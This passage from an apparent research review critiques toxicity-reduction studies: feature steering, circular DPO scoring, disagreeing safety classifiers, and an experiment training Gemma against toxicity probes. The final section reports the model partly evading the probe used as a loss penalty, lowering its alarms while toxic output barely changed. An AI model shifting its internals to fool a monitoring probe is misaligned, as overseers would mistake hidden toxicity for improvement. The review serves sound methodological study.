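Here a_max is the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, and *s* is the strength, which ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. At *s* = 2.5, the push is 2.5 times the largest one the feature normally produces.

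Ablation reduced average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, and steering reduced it further. In GPT-2, subtracting one feature at layer 5 brought the toxicity score close to zero at strengths of 2 and above. But nearly all the sampled output was incoherent from 1.5 upwards, so the near-zero score is not useful evidence about toxicity. Gemma's result is much more convincing, because its score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength while its fluency stayed about the same. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because of its size or its different type of autoencoder.

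Standard benchmarks did not show the collapse in GPT-2. At strength 2.5, accuracy barely changed on seven sets of questions, and the largest drop was about 6%. GPT-2 Small probably scores close to chance on many of these questions, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Researchers who checked only benchmarks would have concluded that the steering was harmless.

Goyal and colleagues tried two ways of steering only when a feature is active: steering the whole text if any token activated the feature, and steering only the tokens that activated it. Both preserved GPT-2's fluency better than constant steering but reduced toxicity less. In Gemma, steering individual tokens at layer 20 worked nearly as well as constant steering.

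Larger autoencoders also made steering less effective. A single feature in a small autoencoder can split into several narrower ones in a larger one, so subtracting any one of them removes only part of the concept. With Gemma's 65,000-feature autoencoder, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average than with the 16,000-feature one. Subtracting all the toxic features together reduced the gap to 0.01.

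For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. They mainly compared their method with other detoxification methods, not with random features of the same strength. The features may also represent offensive words more than hostility. When the researchers asked a steered chat version of Gemma about the history of a swearword, it still explained the history but censored or altered some mentions of the word. They call this ideal, but it also means the intervention suppressed words the model was only mentioning.

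### Circular scoring

An experiment is circular when the measure under test helped to produce the data or the score that confirms it. Lee and colleagues' study of DPO contains a chain of this kind:

1. They trained a probe on Jigsaw's labelled comments.
2. They used the probe to choose the toxic neurons.
3. They used the same probe to generate the rejected texts for DPO.
4. They trained the model to avoid those texts.
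5. They explained the result by changes in the neurons from step 2.
6. They scored the output with Perspective API, which Jigsaw also trained on human-rated comments.

Step 3 relied on PPLM (plug and play language models), a method that shifts a model's activations during generation so that a classifier becomes more confident. For a linear probe that gives the text a toxicity probability *p*, the shift that raises log *p* fastest is:

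(1 − p) **w**

At the layer where the probe is applied, this is the probe direction, **w**. The rejected texts are generated by pushing GPT-2 along **w**, and DPO then trains the model to make such texts less likely. The design therefore partly accounts for any later drop in the activations of neurons close to **w**, and DPO on other data might not act on the same neurons. Yang and colleagues trained on the same 24,576 pairs, so their finding that DPO reduces output along a similar probe has the same weakness.

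The fall in Perspective's score is less circular because Perspective was not used to write the pairs. However, Perspective and the probe may still share mistakes from Jigsaw's labels.

Most of the other experiments have similar links:

| Study | Source of the toxicity measure | Scorer of the output | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | probe trained on Jigsaw comments | Detoxify | both learned from Jigsaw labels |
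| Pettyjohn and colleagues | lists of toxic words | Toxic BERT, a Detoxify model | scorer treats profanity as toxic |
| Goyal and colleagues | features active on profane words | Detoxify | scorer treats profanity as toxic |
| Wehner and Fritz | probe trained on Detoxify's labels | Detoxify | same classifier |
| Wang and colleagues | pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences | Detoxify, plus two of the authors | weaker link |

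To make the DPO pairs in Lee and colleagues' study independent of the probe, a researcher could build them from texts that people have rated. If the neurons closest to the probe still changed most, the explanation would be much stronger. Blind human ratings of a few hundred outputs would be more informative than another classifier trained on the same comments.

### When two scorers disagree

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* presents two methods for finding and weakening toxic layers in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Meow2X compares each layer's average activations on toxic and neutral prompts, then scales down the output of the layers where they differ most. TRNE makes a small permanent change to the weights instead. The researchers scored all output with two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard.

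The classifiers gave very different results for the same text. Before any intervention, LlamaGuard labeled 0.4% of Gemma's output unsafe and PolyGuard labeled 28.2% unsafe. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 2.2% and 37.8%. The classifiers also gave conflicting results on the effects of the interventions. After TRNE edited attention layers, LlamaGuard's results improved, but the share of output that PolyGuard labeled unsafe rose by 4.6 percentage points for TinyLlama and 3.6 for Llama 3.2.

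The results in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* support the claim that the choice of scorer can determine whether an intervention appears to work. They do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that a single scorer systematically understates toxicity. LlamaGuard flags less than PolyGuard, but without human ratings nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. PolyGuard may overstate the problem, since the paper reports that it also penalises refusals and evasive answers. Both classifiers cover risks such as self-harm and privacy violations, which are not toxicity in Jigsaw's sense.

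Some of the reported improvements are also not much larger than the noise. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 outputs per test. If so, the "complete elimination" of unsafe text in Gemma, from 0.4% to 0% according to LlamaGuard, was a change of two outputs. PolyGuard's figure for the unedited Llama 3.2 is 37.8% in one comparison and 39.8% in another, so some of the 5.6-point reduction from editing its MLP layers may be noise.

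TRNE's edit may also be less selective than intended. It subtracts a toxic direction from a layer's output in proportion to how much the input resembles the average toxic input, **μ**_T. The researchers say that neutral inputs pass through unchanged because they are perpendicular to **μ**_T. But average activations on different kinds of text usually point in similar directions. If the average neutral input has the same length as **μ**_T and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, it gets 90% of the correction that **μ**_T gets. The edit would then act almost like constant steering on all text.

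### Training a model against its probe

Researchers can also use a probe as a training signal, but the model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming less toxic. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz tested whether this happens in Gemma 3 1B, using two kinds of training.

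For DPO, they had the model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred text and the one with the highest became the rejected text. In a comparison run, Detoxify chose the pairs. For ordinary fine-tuning, they trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss:

L = L_language + λ p_probe(**h**)

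In DPO, the model learns only from the chosen texts, so training doesn't directly reward hiding toxicity from the probe. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss depends on the activations **h**, so the model can lower the loss by changing them without changing its output.

After training, they measured the share of toxic replies and the AUROC of two kinds of probe. The held-out probes were made before the training and not used in it. The retrained probes were trained on the new model's activations.

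| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Detoxify chooses the pairs | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

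The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time, so DPO with a probe reduced toxicity by more than a third. DPO with Detoxify did slightly better, but it had an advantage because Detoxify also measured the result. With 100 test prompts, the gap between 11% and 15% is only four replies.

Wehner and Fritz were surprised that probes worked better after probe-based DPO than after DPO with Detoxify. They suggest that training the model to prefer replies with low probe scores favors keeping the features the probe uses. A simpler explanation is that the Detoxify run left fewer toxic replies to learn from and to test on. If the AUROC comes from the same 100 prompts, only about 11 replies were toxic, and the AUROC of 0.770 has a standard error of about 0.09. The experiment also used only one random seed.

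Ordinary fine-tuning produced some sign of evasion. The probe used as the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for training probes after fine-tuning without a penalty, while the share of toxic replies fell only from 38% to 35%. A new probe reached 0.973, so the information was still there, in a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the old probe's accuracy. A researcher who kept the old threshold would see fewer alarms and could mistake the drop for a fall in toxicity.
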